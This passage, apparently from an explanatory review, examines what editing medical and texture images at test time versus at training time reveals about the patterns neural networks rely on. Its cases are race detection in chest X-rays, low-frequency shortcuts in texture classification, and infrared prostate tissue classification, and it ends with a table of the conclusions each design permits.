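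| One of nine squares blacked out | Yes | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Only one of nine squares kept | Yes | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Random noise added | No | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blur | No | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Region marked by Grad-CAM covered | No | At least 0.67 |

The radiologists on the team couldn't tell that the high-pass filtered pictures were X-rays, yet new networks still recognised race in them. Networks also recognised race in low-pass pictures, so coarse and fine detail must each carry enough information to identify it.

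The results for the nine squares also point to redundancy, though less strongly than the researchers suggest. They write that one ninth of the image usually worked almost as well as the whole. In the preprint's figures, this holds for the top row, where single squares gave 0.87 or 0.88. The middle row gave 0.81 or 0.82, and the bottom row 0.75, 0.60 and 0.75.

Blur and low-pass filtering both remove fine detail, but they seem to give opposite results. A network trained on sharp X-rays did badly on blurred ones, while networks trained on low-pass filtered X-rays did well until the images were visibly degraded. Both results can be true if coarse detail is informative and a network trained on sharp X-rays relies partly on fine detail. The comparison is rough, because the blur may have been stronger than the filters that did little harm.

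The result for covered regions is harder to interpret. The published paper reports AUCs of at least 0.67, whereas the preprint reported values above 0.86. In both versions, the mask was a rectangle drawn around all the pixels Grad-CAM had marked, so it could hide much more of the X-ray than those pixels.

Gichoya and colleagues also checked whether the networks were recognising something else that differs between the groups. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the list of diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together gave about 0.65. As hospitals record them, these quantities can't account for the networks' performance. However, a network trained on a subset in which every group had the same distribution of diseases reached only 0.75. If balancing the groups meant discarding many X-rays, the smaller training set could explain some of this drop.

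Other image collections seem to contain less that a model can use. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, but they predicted race less well and didn't transfer well between hospitals. The paper attributes the success they did have to using known differences between the patient groups as shortcuts.

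A failure to learn is also weaker evidence than a success. Gichoya and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a network reached an AUC of only 0.66 on chest X-rays from 1,296 patients. They suggest that the low score may be due to the training method, which adjusted only the last layers of an existing network. Retraining gives only a lower bound on the information in the images, since a better training method might find more.

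### Does a diagnostic network use race?

The X-ray experiments show that information about race is available to any network trained on such images, but not that a network trained to detect disease uses it. Banerjee and colleagues came closer to testing this when they froze the weights of a disease-detection network and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, so the network's internal signals did contain the information.

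But the disease network might not use that information for diagnosis. It also started from a network trained on ImageNet, whose general-purpose image features may already predict race to some extent. Repeating the test on the ImageNet network before any training on X-rays would show how much the disease training added to the race prediction.

Gichoya and colleagues write that AI models can detect race in medical images and "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups. They base this on earlier reports of unequal accuracy, and acknowledge that their own study established no new disparities. Unequal accuracy could have other causes, such as differences in label quality. A direct test would change the pattern that reveals race, leave the signs of disease alone and see whether the diagnosis changes. Nobody can run this test yet, because the researchers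 couldn't find a single region or frequency band that carries the information about race.

### When removing a pattern raises accuracy

Retraining without a pattern can also improve a network. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images whose class depends more on texture than on an object's outline, including microscope images of bowel tissue and photographs of textiles and terrain. They used both designs, editing only the test images to see which patterns a network depends on and editing all the images to see which it can do without.

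They edited the pictures with the discrete cosine transform, which Wang and colleagues also used, instead of the Fourier transform. For a row of $N$ pixels, its coefficients are

$$C_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k\,(n + \tfrac{1}{2})}{N}\right)$$

up to a constant factor. Wave $k$ completes $k/2$ cycles across the row. The transform treats the picture as if it continued in a mirror image of itself, so opposite borders don't mix.

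The coefficients for a picture form a square table, with the coarsest in the top left corner. Şirin and colleagues remove them one diagonal at a time, starting from that corner, and call each diagonal a frequency component. The first component is a single coefficient in each colour channel, proportional to the channel's mean. Removing it gives every picture the same average colour.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on unedited images and edited only the test images. The model depended heavily on the first few components. Removing the first one lowered accuracy by 28% on terrain images and 24% on tissue images. On CIFAR-10, whose classes are objects such as ships and horses, the accuracy losses were spread more evenly over the lower half of the spectrum.

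They then removed the lowest components from both the training and test pictures and trained new networks. Accuracy rose by up to 10%. Each accuracy in the table is an average over six training settings. The table covers ResNet-50 with each of two optimisers (the rules that adjust a network during training) and a small vision transformer.

| Components removed | ResNet-50 with SGD, terrain | ResNet-50 with Adam, terrain | Transformer, terrain | Transformer, tissue |
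|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.0% | 69.7% | 57.5% | 78.5% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 76.1% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 76.4% | 61.1% | 82.1% |
| 8 | 75.9% | 75.3% | 61.7% | 82.2% |

An edited picture can't contain more information than the original, because it is computed from the original. The networks trained on full pictures therefore had at least as much information to learn from, so the gain from editing must come from a change in what the networks learned. Şirin and colleagues explain that full pictures allow a shortcut. In their account, networks learn simple patterns first, and coarse patterns, such as shading or camera effects, fit the training labels well enough that the networks never learn the finer ones.

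### Is it a shortcut?

Removing the first component produced most of the gain. For ResNet-50 with SGD, it accounts for 7.0 of the 7.7 percentage points gained by removing four components, so the harm to these networks came mainly from the picture's average colour and brightness.

That leaves at least two other explanations. One is that networks may learn fine detail more easily when it has more contrast. Şirin and colleagues rescale the pictures to a standard mean and spread, separately for each edited version of the training set. If differences in average brightness made up 80% of the variance between pixel values, for example, removing them would leave 20%, and rescaling would then make the remaining detail $\sqrt{1/0.2} \approx 2.2$ times as strong. The gain appeared with both optimisers and several learning rates, so one badly chosen setting is an unlikely cause, but all these runs used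 the separate rescaling. Training on pictures with the first component removed and the original scale kept would test this explanation.

The other explanation is that average brightness is nuisance variation, changing with the weather, the camera or the staining of the tissue. If it is mostly unrelated to the class, it makes the task harder without giving the model a false cue, and removing it helps as any good preprocessing does. A shortcut, by contrast, has to predict the labels in the training data. The researchers could check whether average colours do so by training a network on them alone and comparing its accuracy on training and test pictures.

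The losses at test don't establish what the model uses, because the first component usually holds most of a picture's energy, and a picture without it looks very unlike the training data. Exchanging the average colours of two test pictures would be a gentler edit. Still, the comparison with CIFAR-10 suggests that energy doesn't fully explain the losses, since CIFAR-10 photographs also have most of their energy at low frequencies. They are smaller than the terrain pictures, but that should have made the losses less even. When the researchers shrank the terrain pictures from 224 to 56 pixels across, the loss from removing the first component rose from 28% to 47%.

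A test with artificial fog supports the claim that networks rely on low frequencies. Fog mostly alters these frequencies, and it lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks on the texture pictures by up to 70%. Networks trained without the lowest-frequency components regained up to 40%.

The main result did not hold for every dataset. On satellite images and pictures of galaxies, ResNet-50 also depended heavily on the lowest-frequency components, but removing them from training and test pictures lowered accuracy by about 1%. The coarse patterns were useful here, so relying heavily on them wasn't a mistake. On textiles, the transformers also lost accuracy. Şirin and colleagues think that transformers are more strongly biased toward low frequencies and that the textile photographs, which show people wearing the clothes, have more distracting backgrounds.

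The researchers also tested large pretrained networks. Accuracy rose by up to 1.5% for DINOv2 but dropped sharply for CLIP and for CONCH, a model trained on tissue images and text. These tests address a different question, because the researchers froze the pretrained networks and trained only a new final layer. Most of each network had never been trained on edited images, so a drop in accuracy may reflect unfamiliarity as well as lost information.

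In this study, removing up to 87.5% of the high-frequency components did not reduce accuracy. The useful "higher frequencies" were therefore those just above the coarsest patterns, and accuracy did not depend on the finest detail.

### Ten infrared channels and one average spectrum

Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, found a network that did not use most of the information in its images. They imaged the same slices of prostate tissue in two ways. The infrared images had ten channels, each recording how strongly the tissue absorbs one band of infrared light, which depends on its chemistry. The others were red, green and blue images of the slices after staining with the usual pink and purple dyes. For each kind of image, they trained a ResNet50 to recognise tiles that contain a tumour, repeating the training with 15 different splits of the patients.

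The infrared networks classified 76.4% of test tiles correctly and the stained-tissue networks 83.9%, although the infrared images should have been at least as useful. The uncertainty ranges of these accuracies overlap slightly, but the AUCs, 0.83 and 0.91, differ clearly.

To see what each network depended on, Oh and colleagues edited the test images. They suppressed seven frequency bands in turn, and separately disturbed colour (by altering the channels), texture (by blurring) and shape (by shuffling squares). They measured the change in the prediction with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the predictions $p$ and $q$ before and after the edit with their average $m$:

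$$D_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{m_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{m_c}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (in nats) between the model's predictions before and after an edit is 0 if the prediction stays the same. If the predicted probability of a tumour falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the divergence is 0.10, and if it falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.37.

Colour accounted for 79% of the infrared networks' total response to the three cue edits, shape for 20% and texture for 1%. In the stained-tissue networks, each cue accounted for more than 20%. Across the frequency bands, more than 70% of the infrared networks' response came from frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, while about half of the stained-tissue networks' response came from frequencies above 56 cycles per image.

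These shares depend on how strong each edit is, and stronger changes to the channels would have raised colour's share. In a second experiment without this weakness, the researchers reduced the resolution of the training and test images step by step and trained new networks each time. At the lowest resolution, every tile had one uniform colour, so an infrared tile contained only the ten numbers of its average spectrum. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on the stained tissue but by less than 0.5% on the infrared images.

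Two networks with equal accuracy may work differently. If each is right on 76% of tiles, they could disagree on as many as 48%, provided they were never wrong on the same tile. The researchers therefore compared the predictions tile by tile. The infrared network trained on full images and the one trained on average spectra agreed on 84% of tiles, including shared errors. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 64%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62 for the infrared pair and 0.26 for the stained-tissue pair.

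This is good evidence that the full infrared network mostly behaves as if it used only average spectra. The evidence would be stronger with a baseline for how often two full infrared networks agree when only the random start of training differs. The full network was about 5% more accurate than the other network on its training tiles, so it had learned some spatial detail, but that detail didn't help with new patients.

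### The unused information

Oh and colleagues show that the spatial detail in infrared images is useful, although the retraining result alone might suggest otherwise. They trained another network to turn infrared images into imitations of stained ones, then trained a classifier on the imitations. The classifier reached 83.2%, almost as high as with real stains, and was sensitive to texture and fine detail. As long as the translating network hadn't learned from the test patients' stained slides, it couldn't have added any information about their tumours, so the information the classifier used must already have been in the infrared images.

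Retraining therefore measures what a particular training method can extract from the data, which may be much less than the data contain. Full images gave no advantage over average spectra because the ordinary training method failed to use the spatial detail in either case. This result also casts doubt on the exemption that Hooker and colleagues made for deep networks, since this network ignored most of its input without any explicit rule for selecting features.

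The researchers attribute this to the same preference for simple patterns that Şirin and colleagues describe. The average spectrum is easy to learn and is enough on its own to classify 82.6% of training tiles and 76.0% of test tiles correctly, so training does little to push the network toward harder patterns. Two other results fit this explanation. Compressing the ten channels to three didn't help, so the number of channels wasn't the problem. Among networks trained on single infrared bands, those given more informative bands were less sensitive to fine detail.

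The average spectrum generalises quite well, unlike the shortcut that Şirin and colleagues propose, so suppressing the spectrum is a poor remedy. Randomly altering the channels during training raised accuracy to 79.7%, and the best of the other general methods for improving robustness reached 80.4%. A network given both the infrared image and its imitation stain reached 84.7%.

The failure matters most for small tumours, which hardly change a tile's average spectrum. The infrared networks missed many more of them than the stained-tissue networks did. An accuracy of 76% would have looked acceptable without a network trained on the stained images for comparison.

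### What each design permits

| Design | Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Edit at test | Accuracy falls | This network depends on the pattern, unless the strangeness of the edit caused the fall |
| Edit at test | Accuracy holds | This network can do without the pattern while the rest of the image remains |
| Edit at training and test | Accuracy falls | The pattern helps networks trained in this way, and the original network probably used it |
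| Edit at training and test | Accuracy holds | New networks can do as well without the pattern; the original may still depend on it, and the pattern may still be informative |
| Edit at training and test | Accuracy rises | The pattern, or its effect on the scale of the input, made learning harder |
| Compare the original network's predictions with the retrained network's | They agree as often as two ordinary training runs do | The original network behaves as if it ignored the pattern, at least on these test images |
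| Compare the original network's predictions with the retrained network's | They agree less often | The two networks use different evidence, even if they are equally accurate |
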